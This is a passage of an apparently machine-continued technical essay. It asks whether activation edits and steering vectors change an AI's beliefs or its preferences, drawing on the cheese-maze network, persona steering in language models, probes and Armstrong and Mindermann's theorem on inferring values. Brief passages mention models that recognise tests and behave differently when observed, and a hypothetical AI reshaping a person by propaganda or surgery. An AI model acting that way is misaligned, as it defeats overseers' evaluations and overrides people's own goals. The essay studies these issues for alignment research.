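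In a comment on a later post, a third reader argued that the top-right vector changes the network's perception of the world but not its values. The vector comes from comparing a maze that has a path to the corner with one that doesn't, so adding it should create the illusion of a path. An agent that had always valued going up and to the right would then head for the corner.

Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a region of the maze, which moves with the cheese if the maze has any. He also expected motivation to break down into steps that don't look motivational on their own, so people would keep asking where the motivation really was.

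On this definition, channel 55 is part of the network's motivation because it feeds into the rest of that motivation. But the definition would also cover Franz and his cappuccino. If someone tells Franz that Starbucks has moved across the street, he crosses the street, and his coffee-seeking has a new target in Turner's sense, though most people would say that only his beliefs had changed. The two sides seem to mostly agree about the mechanism. Mini and colleagues summarized it by saying that the channels affect goal-oriented circuits "by passing messages about where the cheese is".

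Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, gave a reason that is easier to test. He said that several channels encode the cheese's location, but each seems to act as a perceptual gate to a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supports this. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 only has an effect in certain parts of the maze. If the network used a single belief about the cheese for everything, changing that belief through any of the channels should have the same effect. A defender of the belief account could answer that the network has several cheese detectors and uses some of them only in certain places. This is more complicated than a single belief, but the data don't rule it out.

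The first reader cared about the label for a practical reason. They argued that editing beliefs is a poor way to control a sufficiently clever agent that makes complicated plans, because a given change in its beliefs won't reliably lead to a given kind of behaviour. If some part of the agent does allow that kind of control, this reader would call that part its values. Turner agreed that belief edits wouldn't give such control, and said he was more interested in how training produces motivation.

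Every edit can be described both ways:

| Edit | Belief account | Preference account | What both predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the eleven channels from another maze | The network takes the cheese to be where it was in the other maze | That place now attracts it | Choices change more often if the cheese was elsewhere |
| Set one activation to +5.5 | It takes cheese to be at the marked square | The marked square now attracts it | It walks to an empty square |
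| Subtract the cheese vector | It no longer registers the cheese | The cheese no longer attracts it | It passes the cheese and heads for the corner |
| Add the top-right vector | It takes a path to the far corner to be open | The corner attracts it more | It goes further into the corner |
| Do both | It misses the cheese and registers a path | It cares less about cheese and more about the corner | It ignores the cheese and goes to the far corner |

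### Less taste for cheese, or less taste for it in one place

Mini and colleagues compared subtracting the cheese vector with removing the cheese from the picture. The network behaved identically in both conditions in two of the mazes they show, but not in a third. They conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at that location, though this doesn't fully explain the effect.

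The match is weaker evidence for the belief account than it seems. The cheese's only effect in the maze is to end the episode, so an agent that sees the cheese but has stopped caring about it would walk just as it would in a maze without any. Both accounts therefore predict the match, and both have trouble explaining the third maze.

The vector's transfer between mazes is a better clue. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the second maze has its cheese within about two squares of the same position. If subtracting the vector reduced the network's preference for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. The vector instead seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location.

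The preference account is consistent with this if cheese can lose its value in one place and keep it everywhere else. That is a state-dependent utility, which is also how agent B could imitate agent A. For most agents, it would be reasonable to rule this out by assuming that cheese is worth the same everywhere. That assumption is harder to defend for this network, because the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner was the strongest predictor of whether the network would go for the cheese.

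With the +5.5 edit, the network sometimes fails to go to the marked square, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. Both the edit and the copied channels also work less well for places far from the network's usual route to the corner. This is expected if the edit makes the network respond as it would to cheese. It counts against the idea that the edit creates a separate desire to stand on that square, because there's no obvious reason why such a desire should weaken in the same places. But it doesn't count against Turner's version, in which the edit moves the target of the existing cheese-seeking.

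### Where in the network the edit works

The reader who thought that subtraction hides the cheese also proposed a way to find where the network moves from perception to planning. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would erase it from the picture, and subtraction should have the same effect at later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. So the layer where subtraction stops working should be where the agent has begun to plan its moves.

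Turner had tried the other layers and, as far as he remembered, only the one halfway through the network gave interesting results. This doesn't fit the prediction very well, since subtraction should work at every layer up to some point and then stop working.

The test itself also has a problem. At the starting square, the terms cancel at any layer whose output is all that the later layers receive, even if the network has finished planning by that layer. Subtraction can fail only after the agent has moved, and it does so when the cheese's contribution to the activations depends on where the agent is. For example, if a layer records that the cheese is four squares to the left of the agent, that is pure perception, but a vector computed at the starting square would be wrong everywhere else. So a failure of subtraction shows that the layer mixes the positions of the agent and the cheese in some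 way, which could happen well before any planning.

The network's architecture gives firmer evidence, because convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring positions. By the layer that contains channel 55, cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can have affected at most 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle at most 100. An activation next to the agent therefore can't yet depend on cheese at the far end of the maze, so it can't encode which way the agent should turn to reach that cheese.

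This rules out a finished plan at that layer, but it doesn't distinguish belief from preference. A mark that means "cheese here" and one that means "good place here" are both local, and the network could compute either without using the agent's position.

Even an edit near the end of the network is ambiguous between a change in belief and a change in preference. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, found channels that correspond to directions in the same network's last convolutional layer. When the total activation of channel 121 is high, the agent goes up. If the cheese is in its usual region, going up then almost always leads toward it. If the cheese is elsewhere, the agent still goes up about 95% of the time when the activation is high, but it usually misses the cheese.

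The follow-up then tested the network with channel 121 set to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The edited network found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the original. In 15.7% of all the mazes, the edited network succeeded where the original had failed, and in 3.5% it failed where the original had succeeded.

Even an edit this late can be described in terms of belief. The write-up's interpretation is that the final layers read a high value in the channel as "path to cheese is UP", a belief that is false in most of these mazes. The write-up also describes the channel as a component that pushes for an action, and both descriptions fit the results.

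It would be natural to treat channel 55 as the end of perception if the cheese's location first became explicit around there, but evidence from the early layers is limited. Trim and Grayston found maps in the network's second block of layers that picked out the agent, but none that picked out the cheese in the same way. However, they judged the maps by eye, and when they grouped the first layer's activations with a clustering method, they did find a group for the cheese. At channel 55's own layer, the groups were too noisy to interpret.

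Using layer position as evidence about beliefs and preferences requires assuming that the network locates objects before computing their value. Nothing in its training required this order. Cheese was the only rewarded object, and its reward was always 10, so a cheese detector and a detector of good things would have given the same output in every training maze.

### Adding and subtracting

The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added.

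Grietzer suggested a perceptual explanation for the first. If the network already detects the cheese, another signal that cheese is present shouldn't change anything, but a signal that it is absent should. A reader suggested a similar explanation for the second. In most mazes there is no path to the far corner, so adding the vector would make the network detect a path that isn't there, while subtracting it would do nothing because there is no detected path to remove.

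The expected-utility rule makes this argument more exact, because a probability can't exceed 1 but a utility has no upper limit. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it sees cheese, values cheese at 10 and values the corner at 12. The cheese has an expected utility of 9.5, so the agent goes to the corner. An edit that makes it certain raises this only to 10, and it still goes to the corner. An edit that doubles the value of cheese raises it to 19, and the agent goes to the cheese. Removing either the belief or the value lowers it to 0. So if the agent is already nearly certain, a belief edit should be able to weaken its pursuit of cheese but not strengthen it much, while a preference edit should be able to do either.

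This is perhaps the best argument for the belief account, but it conflicts with another part of that account. On the belief account, the network often ignores distant cheese because it doubts the cheese is there. If so, adding the cheese vector should remove some of the doubt and send the network to the cheese more often. It had room to improve, since it misses the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square. If the network has no such doubts, something like a preference for the corner has to explain why it ignores cheese it sees. Either way, beliefs alone can't easily explain all the results.

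The argument also depends on the network responding to an edit in proportion to its size, which is doubtful. Each later block begins by replacing negative values with zero, so making a slightly negative activation very negative may do little. A motivational signal could also reach a ceiling if the later layers respond only to whether it exceeds a threshold. And the asymmetry isn't universal, since adding the cheese vector to network number six did increase cheese-seeking in at least one maze.

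Another reader doubted the missing-path explanation of the top-right vector. If the vector changes an attraction to the corner that the network computes from the available paths, then subtracting the vector should reduce that attraction whether or not there is a path. On this view, the asymmetry might weaken or disappear if the researchers edited a later layer, which is more likely to represent an attraction than a path. This prediction is useful, but it relies on the same assumption that the network represents the maze first and evaluates it later.

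Experiments on a different kind of maze-solver suggest that such asymmetries aren't a reliable sign of either belief or preference. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to solve mazes written out as lists of connected squares. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features corresponded to single connections in the maze. These are about as clear a case of belief as one could find in a network, because each represents whether two squares are connected and has nothing to do with what is worth reaching.

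Switching such a feature on, so that the network behaved as though an extra connection existed, generally worked better than switching one off. If asymmetries came only from the limits on probability, removing a connection that the network had registered should have worked well, just as removing the cheese did. In one of the two transformers, every attempt at removal failed because the test mazes had more connections than it could handle, which is unrelated to the asymmetry. The other transformer could handle them and still showed the asymmetry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Subtracting a feature of the world model can therefore fail, just as subtracting the top-right vector does, and whether adding or subtracting fails may depend on how a particular network stores the information.

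### Giving location and value different jobs

Later work on steering agents hasn't settled the matter, and its terminology still varies. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a policy trained to cross a grid to a goal it can reach by two routes. After training, the researchers edit its activations to make it take one route rather than the other, and call the result a route preference. A false belief that the other route is blocked could also explain the change, though a false belief about where the goal is could not, since both routes lead there.

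Decoding information from a network doesn't guarantee that an edit will work, either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in a language-model agent on a grid, the state of the task was easy enough to decode but hard to steer by editing a single layer.

Knowing what the later parts of a network do with a channel helps much more. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found channels that store the network's future moves. A high activation at a position means that when a box is there, the player will push it in that channel's direction. They also found that the filters connecting these channels encode the change in position that a move produces. An edit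 to such a channel is best described as a change of plan, rather than a change in a belief about where the boxes are or a preference about where they should go. Nobody has traced channel 55 forward in this much detail.

Training could also force a network to represent location and value separately. Suppose reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 when the maze had a green border and −10 when the border was red. The network would have to find the cheese in both cases but approach it in only one. Researchers could then look for a channel like 55 and set one of its activations to a high value. The activation would represent the cheese's location if the network approached the marked square when the border was green and avoided it when the border was red, but it would represent attraction if the network approached the square under both colours.

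Even this test works only if the border colour takes effect after the edited layer. If the network had already combined the colour with the location by then, the edit could attract it to the edited location under both colours, even though an earlier layer accurately recorded where the cheese was. The result would also apply only to the new network. In the old one, cheese was never bad, so a single signal could mean both "cheese is here" and "go here".

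## Steered language models described in both vocabularies

Researchers steer language models by adding a vector to the activations at one layer, much as Mini and colleagues edited the maze network. Two recent studies steered some of the same models on the same kind of personality question and measured almost the same quantity, which one group calls the model's belief and the other calls its preference.

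### Steering as a change in the prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that prompts and steering vectors both change how strongly a model believes in a *latent concept*, roughly a hypothesis about what sort of text it should be producing. In the main experiments, the concepts are personas. The model reads a statement, for instance that the speaker will do anything to get what they want, and answers Yes or No to whether it would say this. Each of the five personas (psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist) has 1,000 questions, and the persona's answer is Yes to half of them and No to the rest.

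The researchers pushed the models towards each persona in two ways. They put up to 128 questions in the prompt, already answered as the persona would answer them. They also computed a steering vector, the model's average activations on answers that fit the persona minus its average activations on answers that don't, and added it to one layer at various strengths. In their account, the examples are evidence for the persona, and steering changes its prior probability:

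$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of the persona $c$ against its absence $c'$, given the prompt $x$. The constant $b$ is the log prior odds without steering, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. The exponent $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less, because earlier work found such diminishing returns. To relate belief to behaviour, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with probability $p(c \mid x)$.

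Some invented numbers show how the equation behaves. Let $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, and let steering add 2 to the log-odds. The chance of the persona's answer is then:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| Steered | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The same steering raises the chance by 10 percentage points when there are no examples and by 46 points when there are nine. This is how the equation predicts abrupt shifts. Near the point where the persona becomes more likely than not, a small change in either the steering or the prompt changes the behaviour a lot. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which this happens:

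$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented case, $N^*$ is 16 without steering and 4 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to each model's average behaviour, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossover point $N^*$ was 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona, but the equation predicted its behaviour just as well (0.98). The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

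The equation only works for moderate steering. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern held up to a strength of about 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas and about 1.5 for the nihilist ones. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples, whereas a stronger prior for the persona should have pushed them towards 100%.

### The same quantity as a preference

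*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of steering into "preference" and "utility", but uses neither word in its decision-theoretic sense. Preference here means the model's tendency towards a target concept. If the concept is positive sentiment and the task is to review a restaurant, a model that tends to praise the food has a positive preference. Utility means competence at the task. It is high if the output is a readable restaurant review, whether kind or harsh, and low if the output is gibberish or a Python script.

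They measure both with a matched pair of answers to the same question, one that fits the concept and one that doesn't. If the model gives the first with probability $f$ and the second with probability $g$, then

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{f}{g}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{f+g}{1-(f+g)}.$$

Suppose a model answers a personality question as a psychopath would with probability 0.3, gives the opposite answer with probability 0.6, and otherwise produces something useless. If steering changes the first two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, the odds of the psychopathic answer rise from 1:2 to 5:1, but the chance of a valid answer falls from 90% to 60%. Using the chance of a valid answer to measure utility makes sense for Yes-or-No questions, but it is more doubtful for open-ended writing, because every answer outside the pair counts as a failure, including good ones.

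Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy questions, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. They found a consistent trade-off between preference and utility. As steering got stronger, preference rose roughly linearly, then levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero steering and fell in both directions. They attribute this to strong steering moving the activations outside the region that the later layers learned to handle. This would also explain why Bigelow's very strong steering led to coin-flip answers. An edit that strong is probably better described as damage than as a new belief or preference.

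Their curves usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the data they were fitted to, but they had up to nine adjustable constants, while Bigelow's had four. Curves fitted to one set of questions didn't always predict the results on another. For vectors made by subtracting averages, as Bigelow's were, the preference curves scored between −0.14 and 0.99 on new questions, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than guessing the average every time. Xu and colleagues also reduced the trade-off between preference and utility by training steering vectors to raise preference while protecting utility. These vectors did better on both measures than those made by subtracting averages.

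On the psychopathy questions, Xu's preference is the log-odds of the persona's answer, the same quantity that Bigelow and colleagues predict with their equation and call a belief. Xu and colleagues cite Bigelow's straight-line result as the first stage of their own curve. The two groups therefore don't disagree about the data, and their choice of words isn't evidence about what steering changes. Xu's preference would rise whether a model came to think that the restaurant was good or came to enjoy praising restaurants.

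### One constant, two readings

In Bigelow's account, steering adds the constant $a\,m$ to the log-odds of a response. To see that this could equally be a payoff, suppose a model chooses each answer with probability proportional to its expected payoff. Let $V_c$ be the value of giving the persona's answer when the persona applies and $V_{c'}$ the value of giving the other answer when it doesn't, with mismatched answers worth nothing. The log-odds of the persona's answer are then

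$$\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} + \log\frac{V_c}{V_{c'}}.$$

The examples in the prompt affect the middle term, and steering could affect either of the others. In the invented case, steering adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Either the persona's prior odds rose from about 1:55 to 1:7.4, or they stayed the same and the persona's answer became 7.4 times as valuable.

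The constant can also be a difference between payoffs. Suppose steering gives the model a bonus $r$ for the persona's answer, and the model maximises its expected bonus minus a penalty for departing from its unsteered answers. If the penalty is $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, the best policy multiplies the unsteered odds of the persona's answer by $e^{r/T}$. This adds $r/T$ to the log-odds for every prompt. A bonus of $2T$ would therefore produce the steered row of the table without any change in belief.

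The effects of priors and payoffs add up in the same way in signal detection theory. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes an experiment in which people identified high and low tones and earned four times as much for recognising the high one. For a listener of typical accuracy, the best response was to shift the dividing line between "low" and "high" by 0.4 units in favour of "high". The shift would be the same if both tones paid equally and the high one came up four times as often. (Real listeners shifted less than this, and those with anxiety or low mood shifted slightly the other way.)

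A larger reward also moves a whole response curve sideways, as Bigelow's steering does. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that when one response earns monkeys a larger reward, the S-shaped curve relating their choices to stimulus strength shifts towards that response. Experimenters know whether they changed an expectation or a reward because they set up the task, but they can't tell from a steering vector which one it changed.

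### What separate manipulation rules out

Bigelow and colleagues varied the examples and the steering independently. Their results rule out some alternatives to the idea that steering acts on the prior, but don't establish it. If steering made the model give more weight to each example, its effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples, but the equation fits well with a constant effect. A bonus for the word "Yes" wouldn't explain the results either, since the persona's answer is "No" half the time.

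But a bonus for whichever answer fits the persona would also add a constant, so the experiment shows only that the two terms add, not that the steering term is a prior. Interpreting it as a prior comes from assuming that the model's answer probabilities equal its beliefs, which excludes any effect of payoffs on its answers. Bigelow and colleagues also didn't measure the prior separately, because they estimated $b$ from the same answers.

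Even $b$ could be partly a payoff, because the personas tested are ones that developers suppress after the initial training. They do this with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A low $b$ might mean that the model assigns a low probability to a psychopathic persona, or that training has lowered the payoff for psychopathic answers.

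Assuming a different choice rule wouldn't help to defend the claim that steering changes the prior. Under softmax choice between expected utilities, the log-odds of an answer depend on the probability of the persona, not on its log-odds, so neither a new prior nor a new payoff would generally add a constant to the log-odds of the answer. A good fit to Bigelow's equation is therefore evidence against that rule, whatever steering changes. It favours rules under which a prior and a payoff are interchangeable, so a closer fit can provide less information about which of them changed.

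An announcement like the one that separated the two-door agents would be more informative. If the prompt stated that the persona applies with probability 0.3 and the model accepted this as final, steering should continue to affect its behavior only if it changes a payoff. But it is hard to get a language model to accept a stated probability as final, especially if the steering vector acts on layers after those where the model reads the statement.

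### A persona is not a fact about the world

If steering does change a belief, it would be a belief about which persona applies, which is unlike a belief about where the cheese is. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective. A model predicting the next line of someone else's interview can be wrong about whether the speaker is a psychopath. When the model answers for itself, it's less clear what would make its belief in a persona false, because the persona partly consists of what the model goes on to say. In that case, "the model believes it is a psychopath" and "the model is disposed to answer like one" are hard to tell apart.

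Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task with a clearer standard. The model had to label the sentiment of sentences from financial news, but the examples in the prompt used scrambled labels, so good news might count as "Negative". Their equation predicted the behaviour well here too (0.96). If steering leads the model to label a rise in profits "Negative", it has probably changed the model's belief about what the label means in this prompt, and the model needn't believe that profits have fallen.

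A steering vector named after one concept can change several beliefs. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed its measured belief in anger. This is consistent with the prior reading, because someone who decides that a story is sad may well expect more anger in it.

Some edits clearly change a state that the model goes on to use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained language models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They changed the model's internal record of the current state but left the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's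 answer usually changed to match. A preference for a particular answer wouldn't produce this pattern, because the right answer depends on the move.

Shih and colleagues then tried a common form of steering on the same task. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, nearly as often as the direct edit, but at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations that held the record. On two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish, the steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without the task. Scaled down to that length, they had very little effect. These results show that an edit can produce the right answer without directly writing the state that would normally lead to it. They don't prove that steering only biases the output because,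 as Shih and colleagues point out, later layers might still turn the vector into the right kind of record. The experiments also didn't test Bigelow's persona vectors.

### Looking for beliefs with a probe

If behaviour can't show what a model believes, researchers can look inside it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026) uses probes and also compares the agent's moves with an optimal policy. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, receives the whole grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The grids are 7 to 15 squares wide and range from open floors to mazes.

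The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a preference for one direction. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The association could be a false belief that the key will be useful or a desire to collect keys, and comparing the agent's moves with the optimal policy can't show which.

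The probes used the model's activations from just before it began to reason about its move to classify each square as wall, open floor, agent or goal, with about 70% accuracy. They located the goal only roughly, usually within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map decoded from the activations. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, so the researchers attribute many of the failures to a poor map rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

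A probe gives an independent reading of the agent's belief, so a mistake can count as evidence of a wrong map instead of a different goal, much as the survey answers helped to separate shoppers' tastes from their learning. But the 57.9% calls for caution. Often two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random mistake has a fair chance of looking sensible on a wrong map. The real grid also generally explained the agent's moves better than the single most likely decoded map did. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal.

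The decoded map may also differ from the agent's belief, because the researchers trained the probe to predict the real grid rather than what the agent thinks is there. When the probe puts the goal in the wrong place, the agent may be mistaken, or the probe may have misread an agent that knows where the goal is. A flexible probe can also work out things that the network itself never does, which is a concern here because a linear probe got at most about 39% of the squares right, far fewer than the flexible one.

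*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four tests for whether an internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Passing one isn't enough. For example, many structures in a network could have roughly coherent probabilities without the model relying on them. In the grid study, accuracy is only moderate, and the evidence of use is mixed.

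Even a perfect probe might not resolve the original ambiguity. The agent was always supposed to reach the square marked as the goal, so a probe that finds "the goal" might be detecting a location, a value or both, as with the cheese. The researchers also decoded the distance to the goal to within about three steps. In these grids, a square's value to an optimal agent depends only on that distance, so the decoded distance could be called either a belief about distance or an estimate of value.

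Probes also decoded the model's plans, which are neither beliefs about the grid nor preferences over outcomes. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move 66% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Before it had reasoned, the probe was right 42% of the time, but longer plans were easier to decode. The map became harder to decode after reasoning. So the same activations can be better evidence of a belief at one moment and of a planned action at another.

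To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer did change it, but only at the words describing the grid or at the last word before the answer. Copying at the grid description is much like showing the model a different grid, and copying at the last word is much like copying the other run's decision. Neither result shows where the model stores its belief about the goal between those two points, or whether it stores that belief separately from the goal's value.

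## Inferring a person's values without knowing how rational the person is

Agents A and B have different beliefs or different values, but each opens the door that is best given its own beliefs and values. People are less reliable because they give in to temptation, forget things and plan badly. An observer who wants to learn people's values from their behaviour therefore also has to work out which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't work out both from behaviour alone. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

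### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The *planner* $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, including reasoning skills, habits and biases. The observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and how the environment works, but can't see $p$ or $R$, so more data wouldn't help. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

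Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ for every reward function.

Take an invented person, Nora, whose policy covers three situations. She walks past the cakes in the supermarket, eats cake when a colleague leaves some on her desk, and goes for a run in the evening. Most people would say that she wants to be healthy but can't resist cake that is within reach. These five pairs all produce her policy:

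| Pair | Reward: pass, buy | Reward: eat, decline | Reward: run, rest | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Takes the better action, but eats any cake within reach |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Passes, eats and runs whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the action with the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the action with the lower immediate reward |
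| Sensible, negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Takes the worse action, but eats any cake within reach |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. In the indifferent pair, Nora wants nothing and follows her routine. In the greedy pair, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. In the anti-greedy pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. In the last row, she loves cake and hates running, and eating the cake on her desk is her only rational act.

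An observer who thinks all planners are equally likely learns nothing about Nora's values from watching her. If all that matters about a reward function is which action is better in each situation, there are eight reward functions and eight policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are $8^8$ planners, or about 16.8 million. For each reward function, exactly $8^7$ planners (about 2.1 million) turn it into Nora's policy, so her policy is equally likely under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

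### Belief edits and preference edits as changes to $p$ and $R$

A false belief affects how someone pursues a reward but doesn't change the reward, so it is part of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs alongside forgetfulness and limited planning. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ is the reward, a pure belief edit therefore changes $(p, R)$ to $(p', R)$, and a pure preference edit changes it to $(p, R')$. An observer of a fixed policy sees only what the planner outputs for the agent's actual reward. If $p'(R) = p(R')$, the two edits produce the same behaviour in every situation.

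The two-door agents are an example. Edit A changed the prior, which is part of the planner, and edit B changed the reward, but both edited agents follow the same policy.

But a change of planner can explain more new policies than a change of reward can. A planner can be any function, so there is always a change of planner that would explain a new policy. A change of reward can explain a new policy only if the old planner would produce that policy for some reward. One edit to the two-door agent made the strong "left" cue register as "right", and no utilities over states and actions could produce the resulting policy with the original beliefs. An observer who knows the original planner can therefore tell that the edit changed the planner.

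Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss a case that closely resembles an activation edit. An AI can either leave a person alone or alter them, by anything from propaganda to brain surgery, so that they perfectly pursue a reward the AI has chosen. One description that fits the altered person's behaviour is that they are still rational but have new desires. Another is that their desires are unchanged but their planner no longer serves them. The second description allows Armstrong and Mindermann to say that the AI has overridden the person, since the person now does badly by their own reward. But the person's behaviour doesn't favour the second description over the first.

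This ambiguity is wider than the one between beliefs and utilities. The reweighting rule for the two-door agents multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so it never changes which door is better when the cheese is in a given place. B may care more about cheese on the right, but it still likes cheese. But if we assume nothing about the planner, an agent that always finds the cheese could hate cheese and consistently fail to avoid it.

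A planner also contains much more than beliefs. Nora might eat the cake because she thinks it is good for her, because she cares more about taste than health, or because she has no self-control. Similarly, an edit to the maze network might impair its navigation without changing its representation of the cheese's location or the strength of its preference for cheese. Observers who consider only beliefs and preferences assume that the rest of the planner is unchanged.

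### Watching the person in more places

If an agent always acts optimally, an observer who sees it in enough different environments can learn its reward up to harmless differences such as scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise suggests that experiments in several environments could identify what people value. But if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, seeing it in more environments may not help, because an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, can contain a list of what Nora does in every one of them.

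People don't have a separate planner for each environment, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. If the planner must also be simple, a long list of memorised actions becomes a poor candidate.

But even this does not distinguish the negated pair. If Nora is a perfect planner with reward $R$, she behaves in every environment exactly like someone who has reward $-R$ and always does as badly as possible, because the two minus signs cancel. The tolls and announcements that separated A from B have the same limit, because they reveal an agent's beliefs only if the agent is trying to get what it values.

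Real observers don't see the whole policy either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods for inferring objectives usually assume that an agent behaves independently of how the observer collects data. A language model that recognises tests can violate this assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the model still has a single policy, but the observer may see only what that policy does during tests.

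### The cost of not knowing

There are strict limits on how well an AI can help Nora by choosing a cautious plan meant to do fairly well whatever she values. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. One example in that paper is a house robot that receives the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower. The signal may come from a short circuit, but if any signal could be wrong, the reward for baking cakes could be the false one and standing in the shower could really be good.

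The theorem concerns *regret*, which is the reward that the best plan would have earned minus the reward that the chosen plan earns. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward of plan $\pi$ under reward function $R$, and let $V_R^*$ be the highest total that any plan can achieve. Then for every plan $\pi$,

$$\max_R \left(V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\left(V_R^* - V_R^{\pi'}\right).$$

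The right-hand side is half of the worst regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

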